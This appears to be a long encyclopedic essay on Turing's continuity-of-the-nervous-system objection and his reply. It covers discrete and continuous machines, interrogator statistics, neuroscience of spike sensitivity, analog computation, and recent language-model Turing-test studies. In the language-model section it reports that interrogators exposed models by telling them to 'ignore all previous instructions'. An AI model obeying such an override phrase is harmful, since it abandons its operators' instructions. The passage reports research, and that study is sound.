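# Turing's argument from continuity in the nervous system and his reply

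## Discrete-state machines, continuous machines and the objection

The argument from continuity in the nervous system is an objection to the idea that a digital computer could think. Roughly, the objection is that the brain works with smoothly varying quantities while a digital computer jumps between separate states, so no digital computer can behave as a brain does. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, placed it seventh among nine objections to his view and gave it two short paragraphs. He accepted that the brain and the computer differ in this way but denied that the difference would show in the test he was proposing.

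That test is the imitation game. In its first form, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges messages with both by teleprinter and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. The interrogator therefore cannot judge by looks or voice, or ask for a physical demonstration. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place, and later in the paper the contest is between a machine and a man. He proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces the paper's background to at least two seminars on minds and machines at Manchester University in late 1949, where Turing took part in arguments of this sort.

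### Machines that click

Turing allowed only digital computers into the game, and he classed them among the discrete-state machines, which have clearly separate states and pass between them "by sudden jumps or clicks". His example is a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, so that it has three resting positions, q1, q2 and q3. A lever can hold it still. A lamp lights when the wheel is at q3. The next position depends only on the present one and on the lever:

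| Lever | From q1 | From q2 | From q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Holding the wheel | q1 | q2 | q3 |

The table and the rule about the lamp describe the machine completely. Anyone who knows that the wheel is at q1 and that nobody will touch the lever can predict its position in a million seconds. It will be at q2, because a million divided by three leaves a remainder of one. A computer is the same kind of machine with a far longer table. Turing wrote that the Manchester computer of the day had about $2^{165,000}$ states.

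Turing added that, strictly speaking, discrete-state machines do not exist: "Everything really moves continuously." The wheel passes through every angle between one resting position and the next, and a light switch has positions between on and off. Calling the wheel a discrete-state machine means that its resting positions are too far apart to confuse, and that one can safely ignore the time it spends between them.

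Turing had already made this point in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" (reprinted in Copeland 2004, *The Essential Turing*). He called a machine discrete when it is "natural" to describe its possible states as separate from one another. The states of a continuous machine form a smooth space, with other states between any two, and its behaviour traces a curve through that space. Turing wrote that all machinery can be regarded as continuous, but that it is usually best to regard it as discrete when possible.

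The report also gives an example in which a one-microfarad capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, holds a single binary digit as either +100 or −100 volts. Voltage varies continuously, and heat constantly disturbs it, so a meter will never read exactly 100. This random disturbance, called noise, limits how finely anyone can tell the values of a quantity apart. But at room temperature the noise on such a capacitor is typically under a ten-millionth of a volt, and the reading would have to be wrong by 100 volts to mistake one digit for the other. Turing put the chance of that at $10^{-1.2 \times 10^{16}}$, and the textbook formula for thermal noise makes it smaller still. A continuous device with two well-separated regions of voltage can therefore serve as a discrete one for any job that anybody could finish.

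Even when the states are far apart, small disturbances could still add up. In the 1947 lecture Turing explained how engineers prevent this in a mercury delay line, a tube in which pulses of sound store digits. Each time the pulses reach the far end, a circuit reads them and sends fresh ones through the tube, so slight blurring doesn't build up from one trip to the next. A clock marks the instants at which a pulse should be present, which lets one treat time, too, as a series of separate moments.

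### Universality and the gap it leaves

Given the table for the three-position wheel, a person with a pencil could work out what the wheel will do. A digital computer could do the same by storing the six entries and the rule about the lamp, then repeatedly looking up the next position from the present one and the lever and reporting whether the lamp is lit. With a different table, it would mimic a different machine. Universality is this ability of one digital computer to mimic any discrete-state machine, given enough storage and speed and a new program for each machine. Turing concluded that if a discrete-state machine and a computer mimicking it were the two players in the imitation game, the interrogator would be unable to tell them apart.

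If the brain were a discrete-state machine, universality would guarantee that some imaginable computer could give the same typed answers, however large the brain's table of states. The remaining questions would be about size, speed and how to find the program. But a continuous machine has no such table, since another state could always be inserted between any two. Universality alone therefore gives no reason to think a computer can imitate a continuous brain, though it may still be possible.

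Turing's usual example of a continuous machine was the differential analyser, which solved differential equations (equations that relate a quantity to its rate of change). In the mechanical version, shafts represent quantities by how far they turn. The main component is the integrator, a flat turning disc with a small upright wheel resting on its face. The disc's surface moves faster further from the centre, so it turns the wheel faster there. If the disc turns by a small amount $dx$ while the wheel is at a distance $y$ from the centre, the wheel turns by an amount proportional to $y\,dx$. As the disc turns and $y$ varies, the wheel's total rotation is proportional to $\int y\,dx$.

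To solve an equation, the operator connects integrators in a loop. For example, the equation $y'' = -y$ describes a weight bouncing on a spring. A motor turns two discs at a steady rate to represent time. The first integrator adds up the acceleration to produce the velocity. A shaft carries the velocity to the second integrator, which adds it up to produce the position $y$. Another shaft carries $y$ back through a reversing gear to set the distance of the first wheel, because the equation makes the acceleration equal to $-y$. A pen on the position shaft then draws a sine wave, without any part of the loop handling digits.

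The drawback is limited precision, because the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the parts are machined and how firmly the wheel grips the disc. In his 1947 lecture, Turing estimated that each further decimal digit from such a machine required a complete redesign and perhaps ten times the money, whereas doubling the number of digits in a digital machine took less than double the equipment.

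### Where Turing put the brain

In 1947 Turing briefly classed the brain with digital machines. After saying that the clock makes discrete operation possible, he remarked that all the other digital computing machines he knew of also used one, "except for human and other brains". Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* on The Brains Blog, takes this to imply that brains are digital computing machines. The wording does imply that, but Turing made the remark in passing while explaining how a computer's memory works, so it is weak evidence of a settled view.

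In the 1948 report, Turing classified machines more deliberately, as discrete or continuous and as "active", like a bulldozer, or "controlling", meaning that they deal only with information. The entry for the brain reads: "probably Continuous Controlling, but is very similar to much discrete machinery". The telephone and the differential analyser are in the same class, but without the qualification. Gonçalves connects the qualification with the digital character of nerve impulses, though how far nerve signals are digital is a matter for neuroscience. Turing then went further, writing that there seemed every reason to believe that brains could have been truly discrete "without any change in their essential properties". He wrote that discreteness helps only the theorist and serves no evolutionary purpose, so one shouldn't expect it to have evolved. If he was right, the continuity objection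 rests on an accidental feature of brains. But he didn't argue for this belief in the passage, and someone who thinks continuity matters to thought will not share it.

By 1950 Turing had replaced "probably" with "certainly", writing that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine". As The Brains Blog points out, he did not call it an analog computer, a machine that calculates by using physical quantities to represent those in a problem, as the differential analyser does. Although he grew surer over four years that the brain was continuous, he seems never to have thought that this mattered much. In a letter of about June 1951, which Gonçalves prints, he doubted that anyone would find an essential difference between brains and computing machines in the behaviour of neurons. He wrote that if a neuron could be described as a random process, a large and fast enough computer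 could calculate samples of its behaviour.

### The objection in steps

Turing gave the objection three sentences, which come to this:

1. The nervous system is not a discrete-state machine.
2. A small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse that goes out.
3. So one cannot expect a discrete-state system to mimic the behaviour of the nervous system.

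The conclusion needs another assumption, which Turing did not state. A discrete-state machine keeps each quantity to a limited number of digits, so its stored value for a smoothly varying quantity will nearly always be slightly wrong. Suppose an incoming impulse has a size of 0.73846 on some scale and the computer stores 0.738. If the neuron is sensitive enough, the computed size of the outgoing impulse may be far from the real size. That impulse then reaches other neurons, where the error can grow again.

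The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reconstructs the objection somewhat differently. It treats the sensitivity of neurons as Turing's evidence that the brain is continuous, and it takes the objection to challenge the claim that a discrete-state machine could be intelligent. Turing's own sentence is about mimicking behaviour, which is the narrower claim and the one relevant to the game. It is harder to say whether sensitivity serves as evidence of continuity, because that depends on how the two are related, and the objection does not clearly separate them.

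### Continuity and sensitivity

A system is sensitive to initial conditions when a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one later. In many continuous systems, such differences shrink instead. Suppose two marbles are released a centimetre apart in a smooth bowl of treacle, and each sinks so that its distance from the bottom halves every second. After ten seconds, they are less than a hundredth of a millimetre apart. A computer that recorded a marble's starting point with an error of a millimetre would still predict its final position almost exactly, even though the system is continuous.

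Discrete machines can be very sensitive to small changes. Consider one with a thousand states, numbered 000 to 999, that multiplies its number by seven at each step and keeps the last three digits. Started at 500, it stays at 500 forever. Started at 501, it goes to 507, 549, 843, 901 and 307. Real programs often behave like this, and Turing's description of how a computer follows instructions shows why. In one of his examples, the machine must jump to a different instruction if a certain place in its store contains 0, and otherwise continue in order. Changing that digit may change everything the program does from then on. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra generalized the point. In *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, he treated flipping one bit as the smallest possible change to a computer's store, and defended his earlier claim that computing has no meaningful measure under which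 small changes have small effects.

This seems to conflict with something Turing said a few pages before the objection. He wrote that in the universe as a whole, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He called it an "essential property" of discrete-state machines that this does not happen, so reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge any number of steps later. The claim is false if it covers every small difference, as 500 and 501 show, but it is true of differences too small to move the machine from one state to another. If the capacitor sits at 99.9 volts instead of 100, it still holds the same digit, and nothing later in the calculation depends on the missing tenth of a volt. "Reasonably accurate" therefore has to mean accurate enough to identify the state. If the state and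 the inputs are known, the table gives every later state exactly.

So a discrete-state machine is insensitive to differences below a certain size. The inference from sensitive neurons to a continuous brain therefore holds if differences in an impulse matter however small they are, because no set of well-separated states will then capture what the neuron is doing. If they matter only down to some limit, the inference fails, because a sufficiently fine discrete description might be enough. Giuseppe Longo, in *Laplace, Turing and the "imitation game" impossible geometry*, describes the game as a contest between a discrete system and a continuous one. He shows how odd this pairing is, since Turing stresses that his machine is predictable in the way Laplace thought the universe was, and then sets it to imitate a brain that isn't.

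The objection applies only to a system that is both continuous and sensitive, where rounding is unavoidable and the errors grow. Because of universality, a computer can follow a discrete system without error, even a sensitive one. In a continuous but insensitive system, rounding errors die away, as they do with the marbles. If an error instead doubles at every step, a computer that starts out wrong by one part in ten billion will be wrong by the full size of the quantity after about 33 steps, and each extra decimal digit of precision adds only three or four steps. If a brain behaved this way, no computer with a fixed number of digits could predict for long what that particular brain would do. Whether the computer would therefore fail to *mimic* the brain depends on whether mimicking means giving the very answers this brain would have given or giving answers of the kind a person gives. Turing's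 reply, with its differential analyser typing out values for pi, relies on the second meaning.

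## Turing's reply and what the interrogator could detect

Turing began by granting that a discrete-state machine must differ from a continuous one, but he argued that the interrogator could not take advantage of the difference under the rules of the game. The interrogator sees only typed text, which is discrete whatever machine produces it. A shaft in a differential analyser can stop anywhere between 3.135 and 3.145, but if the machine types its answers to two decimal places, it will type 3.14 for nearly all of those positions. Asking for more decimal places makes the list of possible answers longer, but it is still finite.

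### The right sort of answer

Turing made his case with the differential analyser, a continuous machine much simpler than a brain. Some analysers typed their answers, so they could take part in the game. The other player was a digital computer pretending to be an analyser. Turing accepted that the computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer, but thought it "quite capable of giving the right sort of answer".

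Turing's example is a request for the value of pi. A computer can work out pi far more accurately than an analyser can, so it could give itself away by being too accurate. Turing suggested that it choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. These answers have a mean of 3.1406 and a standard deviation of about 0.009. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would likewise make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In his specimen dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives a total that is 100 too low.

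Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take Turing to be saying that a discrete machine can imitate a continuous one with very small errors. The pi example doesn't quite fit that reading. Even if the analyser's errors follow exactly the probabilities that Turing listed, the discrete machine and the analyser will type the same value only about 37% of the time. But two such analysers would agree just as rarely, so the interrogator can't learn anything from a mismatch. The discrete machine only has to give each answer with about the same probability as the analyser.

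### How much the interrogator could learn

Turing wrote that the interrogator would find it "very difficult" to tell the two machines apart, but he gave no calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a real analyser's probabilities differ a little from the computer's:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer (Turing's figures) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
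| Analyser (invented figures) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

An interrogator who knows both rows sees one answer, which is equally likely to have come from either machine. The best policy is to name the machine that types that value more often, which is the computer for 3.13 and 3.14 and the analyser for the rest. These guesses are right 70% of the time when the computer answered and 33% of the time when the analyser did, an average of 51.5%. Seeing one answer from each machine side by side, as in the actual game, raises the average only to 51.8%.

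More answers help, but slowly. If the interrogator gets $n$ independent answers from one machine, a result called Pinsker's inequality limits the chance of a correct guess to at most

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}}, \qquad D=\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $q_i$ are the computer's probabilities and $p_i$ the analyser's. $D$ measures how far apart the two rows are, and here it is about 0.0026. For a hundred answers the limit comes to about 68%. (The best achievable figure is nearer 64%.) To be right 95% of the time, the interrogator would need roughly two thousand answers.

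This assumes that the answers are independent, and a real analyser's answers may not be. If a gear is cut slightly wrong, every run will err in the same direction, and the machine might type 3.15 ten times in a row. A computer that draws each answer independently will give ten identical answers only about once in 400 attempts. An interrogator could therefore expose the computer by repeating the question, even though each answer is plausible on its own. The programmer can fix this by having the computer draw an error once, keep it for the whole game and add a little fresh scatter to each answer. So the computer has to match the probabilities of whole sequences of answers, which Turing's example doesn't require.

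Oppy and Dowe doubt that Turing's considerations show that discrete machines could pass whenever continuous ones can. Their doubt seems right about the pi example, since one question about one number can't settle the general case. But Turing could have used a more general argument. A typed conversation of limited length can go only finitely many ways, even counting pauses to the nearest tenth of a second. At each point a player, continuous or not, has some probability of typing each possible reply. Turing had already described a digital computer with a "random element", which can in effect throw a die. Such a computer could store the probabilities to as many digits as necessary and draw its replies accordingly, and no interrogator would then do noticeably better than chance at telling the two apart.

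Nobody could build such a machine, because a keyboard with 30 keys allows more than $10^{147}$ different messages of 100 characters, and nobody would know what probabilities to store. The argument shows that the interrogator can't identify a player from continuity alone, but it leaves open whether anyone could write a workable program.

### Random samples of neurons

Turing applied the same idea to the brain in a letter written around June 1951. Gonçalves identifies the recipient as the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley. Turing treated neurons as random processes and first wrote that a computer could calculate the behaviour of any mechanism built from them. He then corrected himself, saying it would be more accurate to say that one can calculate "random samples" of that behaviour.

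The correction matters because a sample is something the mechanism might have done, just as 3.13 is a value an analyser might have typed. A computer that samples doesn't need the exact size of every impulse in a particular brain, so neurons' sensitivity to small errors no longer rules out the imitation. It still needs the right probabilities, including how one neuron's behaviour depends on another's, for the same reason that the imitation analyser needs to keep its error from one answer to the next.

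Turing thought the difference between brains and machines was largely a matter of quantity, and that a thinking machine might need more storage than anyone would ever have. Even with enough storage, people might never find the program. He wrote that a successful machine would still not be a man, only "another species of the thinking genus".

### Longo's restart

Giuseppe Longo argues in *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"* (2002) that an observer can identify the computer by making both players start again. The players in his version are a program and a physical system, rather than a man, a woman and a machine, and the observer sees only the numbers they produce.

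One of Longo's examples is a double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from the end of another, whose motion is sensitive to initial conditions. On the first run, the simulated pendulum and the real one follow different paths, but neither path is more realistic than the other. The observer then has both restarted from the same values, say 3 and 7. The program starts from exactly 3 and 7, makes the same rounding errors as before and traces the same path. The real pendulum can only be returned to somewhere in a small interval around those values, so after a while its second path departs from its first. The observer can then identify the program as the one that repeated its path. Longo thinks this test would distinguish a turbulent river from its simulation in moments, while a pendulum needs a little longer.

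Longo recognises that Turing's pi passage suggests an obvious defence, which is to have the program add some randomness. He answers that such a program no longer models the system. A model runs the equations that determine the system's behaviour, while an imitation only has to produce output that an observer can't distinguish from the real thing. He grants that a program can perfectly imitate the most unstable systems, such as dice, because no known method distinguishes their results from random numbers. With moderately unstable systems, a good mathematician can sometimes work out the underlying law from the record and notice that the random numbers don't obey it.

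The programmer could instead run the correct equations and add small random disturbances on the second run. Longo concedes that this may successfully imitate many systems, so he turns to turbulence. Turbulent flows contain structures such as vortices, which last far longer than a purely statistical theory would predict. A random disturbance mid-calculation may break up a vortex in a way that no real fluid would, and Longo expects an expert to notice this, as one would notice a stone thrown into a whirlpool.

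In the abstract of *Laplace, Turing and the "imitation game" impossible geometry*, Longo promises to show that many physical processes can be told apart from a computer, but he calls this last step a thesis. He bases it on past experience with numerical methods, and it seems to leave the programmer a way to avoid detection. The programmer can restrict the randomness to the starting values, shifting each by less than the observer can measure, and then let the equations run undisturbed. The second run will differ from the first for the same reason that the real pendulum's does, and no random jolt midway will break a vortex. Rounding errors are a separate problem, but they don't bring back the exact repetition that Longo's test relies on.

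The imitation game doesn't let the interrogator order a restart. Turing's rules allow questions but not practical demonstrations, and nobody can return a person to an earlier state. The interrogator can repeat a question, but a person will remember having heard it. A program that stores the conversation will also be in a different state the second time, so it may answer differently even if it has no randomness.

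Interrogators could come closest to restarting the machine by comparing sessions. Turing imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. If two of them opened with the same question, and a program without a random element began both sessions in the same state, it would give them identical replies. Interrogators who pooled their transcripts might well notice the repetition. A random element removes this clue, and Turing had allowed for one. He added that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since a machine without one could produce a similar effect using the digits of pi.

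Whether conversation resembles turbulence is less clear. Longo's expert can compare direct measurements of the flow with good equations, while an interrogator has only a few lines of text and no equations for how a person's talk should develop. Still, some things in a conversation last, such as a topic or a life story, much as a vortex lasts in a flow. A player who claims to have grown up in Leeds and ten minutes later says it was Naples has broken that continuity. Crude random replies would produce such contradictions, but digital computers are good at storing things, so they could avoid them by recording what they have already said and keeping to it.

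### If thought requires continuity

Oppy and Dowe object that Turing's reply, which concerns behaviour, may miss the point even if it succeeds. Someone who believes that only a continuous machine can really think will not change their mind when a discrete machine succeeds in the game, but will conclude that the test is no good.

This is a fair limit on the reply, though it is less clearly a mistake by Turing, because his version of the objection was about mimicking behaviour. Oppy and Dowe suggest first asking whether we have good reason to think that people are not "essentially discrete-state machines" when it comes to thinking, and then asking the believer why thought should require continuity. They cite the philosopher Ned Block, who pointed out in 1981 that nothing in our concept of intelligence rules out intelligent beings with digital working parts, or with senses that register only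 separate levels.

Block's point shifts the burden of argument, but it doesn't prove that digital thought is possible. Similarly, the concept of a living thing doesn't include carbon, but it could still turn out that only carbon chemistry supports life. Block also criticized the Turing test. In the same 1981 paper, he imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies, much like the impossible table of probabilities above, and argued that it would have no intelligence. So one can reject the continuity requirement and still think that passing the test proves little.

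In *The Annotation Game*, a passage-by-passage commentary on Turing's paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2008) agrees that a computer can simulate almost anything, including the brain, as closely as one likes. He attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis, although the original thesis is narrower and concerns what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Harnad then asks why only computers should be eligible for the test. He would also admit robots with analog parts and any other physical system that can do what people do. On this view the continuity objection matters much less, because if discrete machines proved inadequate, engineers could enter a continuous one.

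Harnad also wants a much harder test. He thinks a simulated robot doesn't act in the world, just as a simulated aeroplane doesn't fly, so a candidate must be able to do things as well as talk. He also wants its performance to be indistinguishable from a person's to anyone, for a lifetime if necessary, which is a much stricter standard than the published trials used.

### Language models in the game

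In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report an experiment whose results they first released in 2025. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Some of the language models received only brief instructions and background information. Others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

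The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

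Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person, and both models with personas passed. Jones and Bergen later ran a replication with 15-minute games, testing LLaMa again along with the newer GPT-5. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models passed at that length too.

Turing's criterion was whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a computer as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. People often cite a different pass mark, taken from his statement that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this statement was a prediction about computers around the year 2000.

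By the standard of the pi example, a perfect imitation would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so its messages differed detectably from people's, but interrogators took the difference as a sign of a human. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 three-party games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and expected judges to detect the model. The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but of the 23 judgements that mentioned it, 2 were correct and 15 were wrong. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though the typical judge asked only about five questions. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The model was also given the length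 of the human's answer to match, which may have helped it avoid detection.

Other results are less favourable to the machines. *Who are you?* describes an earlier trial in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted with one partner for two minutes. When the partner was a bot, they were right 60% of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, on tasks ranging from conversation to estimating colours. They found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing.

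None of the questioning strategies that Jones and Bergen describe exploits continuity. Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The last two methods work by exposing quirks of language models and would be useless against some other discrete machine.

A language model produces text in nearly the way Turing's pi example describes. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities come from training on text that people wrote, and they depend on the conversation so far. The model never calculates the size of a nervous impulse. Its "neural network" takes its name and some loose inspiration from the brain but doesn't simulate one.

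These passes are therefore good evidence against the objection as Turing stated it. The objection assumed that a discrete machine would have to follow the nervous system closely to mimic its behaviour, and that small errors would make the machine's behaviour diverge. Language models mimic typed conversation, at least for the length of these games, without following the nervous system at all. Their success is not evidence that a digital simulation of a brain would behave as the brain does, because nobody in these experiments simulated a brain.

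## Analog computation, noise and the nervous system

Turing gave no physiological evidence for either factual premise of the objection, and the premise about errors is oddly worded. It concerns the "size" of the impulse that leaves a neuron, but most neurons send impulses, or spikes, of about the same size each time. Such a neuron fires a full spike if its input reaches a threshold and otherwise doesn't fire.

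In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts based a theory of cognition on this all-or-none law. According to The Brains Blog, they treated neurons as logic gates, devices that turn a few binary digits into one, and argued that networks of neurons compute as digital computers do. Time in their model also advanced in equal steps. A brain that worked this way would be a discrete-state machine, so a universal digital computer could imitate it and the objection would fail.

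Real neurons fit the model only partly. Spikes don't follow a clock, so their timing varies continuously even if their size doesn't. The voltage across a neuron's membrane also rises and falls smoothly before the neuron fires, and some cells in the retina pass on graded voltages without spiking. Turing's sentence therefore needs only a small correction, to refer to errors in voltage instead of errors in the size of an impulse. If a neuron fires at −50 millivolts and its true voltage reaches −49.9, a computer that stores the value as −50.1 will miss the spike.

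### The Macy conference

In March 1950, seven months before Turing's paper appeared, scientists argued over the same question at the Seventh Macy Conference on Cybernetics in the United States. The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard proposed that neural computation is more analog than digital, and McCulloch, Pitts, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener were among those present for the discussion. Piccinini finds that the speakers used the two words in at least three senses, as some of them noticed at the time:

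| Applied to | "Digital" | "Analog" |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Separate values | Smoothly varying values |
| Machines | Computers that manipulate strings of discrete states | Differential analysers, which integrate continuous signals |
| Codes | Numbers written in digits | Quantities that rise and fall with what they represent |

The nervous system can be digital in one of these senses and analog in another. A spike either happens or doesn't, so it is a discrete variable. But neurons carry much of their information in firing rates (the number of spikes per second), and a rate that rises with the pressure on the skin is an analog code.

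The philosopher Corey Maley, whose 2011 paper Piccinini cites for the sense of "analog" that concerns codes, separates "analog" from "continuous". In Maley's account, a representation is analog if its magnitude varies with the magnitude it stands for, whether smoothly or in steps. An hourglass filled with a few hundred marbles instead of sand would still be an analog timer. The objection is about continuity, so evidence that neurons use analog codes does not by itself support it. Such a code can use the number of spikes in a tenth of a second, which is always a whole number.

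At the conference Pitts remarked that digital and analog devices "are not logical opposites", so a third kind was possible. The engineer Julian Bigelow thought the comparison with computers was useful only while it brought new insight, and that it might soon be better to study where the nervous system differs from the model. In 2013 Piccinini and Sonya Bahar took up the idea of a third kind, pointing out that firing rates are graded, like the signals in an analog computer, but the spikes themselves are separate. They concluded that neural computation is a kind of its own, because neural signals are neither continuous nor strings of digits.

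Their view is consistent with Turing's premise, since a brain of this third kind is not a discrete-state machine. Measurements are still needed to find out how small a change in continuous quantities, such as voltages and spike times, can affect what the brain does.

### One extra spike

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, asked whether networks in the cortex amplify small disturbances. In living rats, they recorded the voltage inside neurons of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated from these recordings that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons that receive its signals. When they recorded simultaneously inside one neuron and outside its neighbours, a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the local network.

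If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes after two rounds and about 17 million after five. Inhibition must prevent such growth, or any stray spike might set off a seizure. But even if the total is held down, which neurons fire, and when, could soon be quite different. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, review experiments in which activating a single cortical neuron measurably affected movement, perception or the state of the whole brain.

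So the second premise is roughly right, but brains also produce stray spikes on their own, which weakens the objection. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification keeps the membrane voltage fluctuating by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts regardless of the stimulus, and they called these fluctuations pure noise. A brain that needed every spike to be exactly right could hardly do anything reliably. They reasoned that the cortex must therefore rely either on firing rates, which average over many spikes, or on very large and fast jumps in voltage. Such jumps were very rare in their recordings, so they favoured rates.

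Later experiments complicate this conclusion. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while imaging roughly 100 to 300 neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours fired more than before, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Doubling the number of added spikes raised the response by only about a fifth. A program could identify the stimulated neuron from its neighbours' activity alone with about 60% accuracy, so the disturbance briefly carried information about its source.

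Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found much less noise in mice actively touching things with their whiskers. More than 70% of the recorded spikes came within millisecond-scale periods after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) describes a detailed computer model of rat cortex that suggests how both findings could hold. Random release of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals between neurons, made the model's activity diverge rapidly, yet even weak sensory input could briefly overcome this and produce reliable spike times.

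So spike timing may matter as well as firing rates, but that is not enough to support the objection from continuity. If timing matters to a tenth of a millisecond, a spike within a 30-millisecond window has 300 distinguishable positions, and a computer can store its position in nine binary digits.

### What a continuous machine can compute

A more ambitious objection would be that a continuous brain can carry out computations that no digital computer can, however many digits it keeps. The mathematics behind this question goes back to 1941, when Claude Shannon described an idealised differential analyser, the General Purpose Analog Computer. It consists of units that supply a constant, add, multiply or integrate. After other mathematicians had repaired gaps in Shannon's work, they could show that the functions this machine traces out are exactly the components of solutions to equations of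 the form

$$y' = p(y,t)$$

where $y$ is a list of quantities and $p$ a list of polynomials. The equation for the weight on a spring can take this form.

For a long time people thought Shannon's machine was weaker than a digital computer. It cannot generate the gamma function, which extends the factorials to numbers between the integers, although a digital computer can calculate that function to any desired accuracy. In *Polynomial differential equations compute all real computable functions on computable compact intervals*, Bournez, Campagnolo and colleagues (2011; result from 2007) argued that the weakness lay in the rules for using the machine. Shannon's machine had to output $f(t)$ at time $t$, while a digital computer can keep improving its answer for as long as it runs.

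Bournez and colleagues gave the analog machine the same freedom. The operator sets $x$ as a starting value, and the machine produces two outputs such that

$$|f(x)-y_i(t)| \le y_j(t), \qquad y_j(t)\to 0.$$

Here $y_i$ is the current estimate of $f(x)$, and $y_j$ is a bound on its error that shrinks towards zero. Under this definition, the analog machine can compute the same functions on a closed interval as a Turing machine, including the gamma function, which was previously an exception. A Turing machine, Turing's 1936 mathematical model of a digital computer with unlimited storage, computes such a function if it can give $f(x)$ to within $2^{-n}$ for any $n$.

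To show that the analog machine can do everything a Turing machine can, the proof has to make smooth equations behave like a digital machine. It represents the Turing machine's state and the contents of its tape by whole numbers, and corrects small errors with the function

$$\sigma(x)=x-0.2\sin(2\pi x).$$

If a value that should be 3 has drifted to 3.3, applying this function repeatedly gives about 3.110, 2.983 and 3.004. Any error smaller than a half shrinks like this. Refreshing the pulses in Turing's mercury delay line corrects errors in the same way, so the continuous machine matches the digital one by imitating it.

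The other half of the result, which bears more directly on the objection, is that a digital computer can calculate whatever this analog machine computes. This holds only if the machine's constants are computable numbers, those whose digits some program can generate. Without that condition, as Bournez and colleagues note, the analog machine can trivially compute more than any Turing machine.

Analog machines don't obviously have an advantage in speed either. An analog machine can finish sooner if everything in it runs faster, so Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, measure its effort by the length of the curve that the solution traces rather than by time. If effort is measured this way for analog machines and in steps for digital computers, both can solve the same problems with effort that grows no faster than a power of the input's size.

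### Infinitely precise weights

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied a network with a fixed number of artificial neurons, whose constants are the weights, or strengths, of the connections. The network is as powerful as a Turing machine if the weights are fractions. Allowing any real numbers as weights makes it more powerful than a Turing machine, and so an example of hypercomputation.

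A simplified version shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose all computer programs are listed in order, and one of the network's weights is a binary number between 0 and 1 whose $n$th digit is 1 if the $n$th program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No program can generate all these digits. The network can find the $n$th digit by doubling the number $n-1$ times, dropping any whole-number part each time, and checking whether the result is at least a half. It can therefore determine whether any given program stops, which no Turing machine can do in general, but only because the weight already contains the answers.

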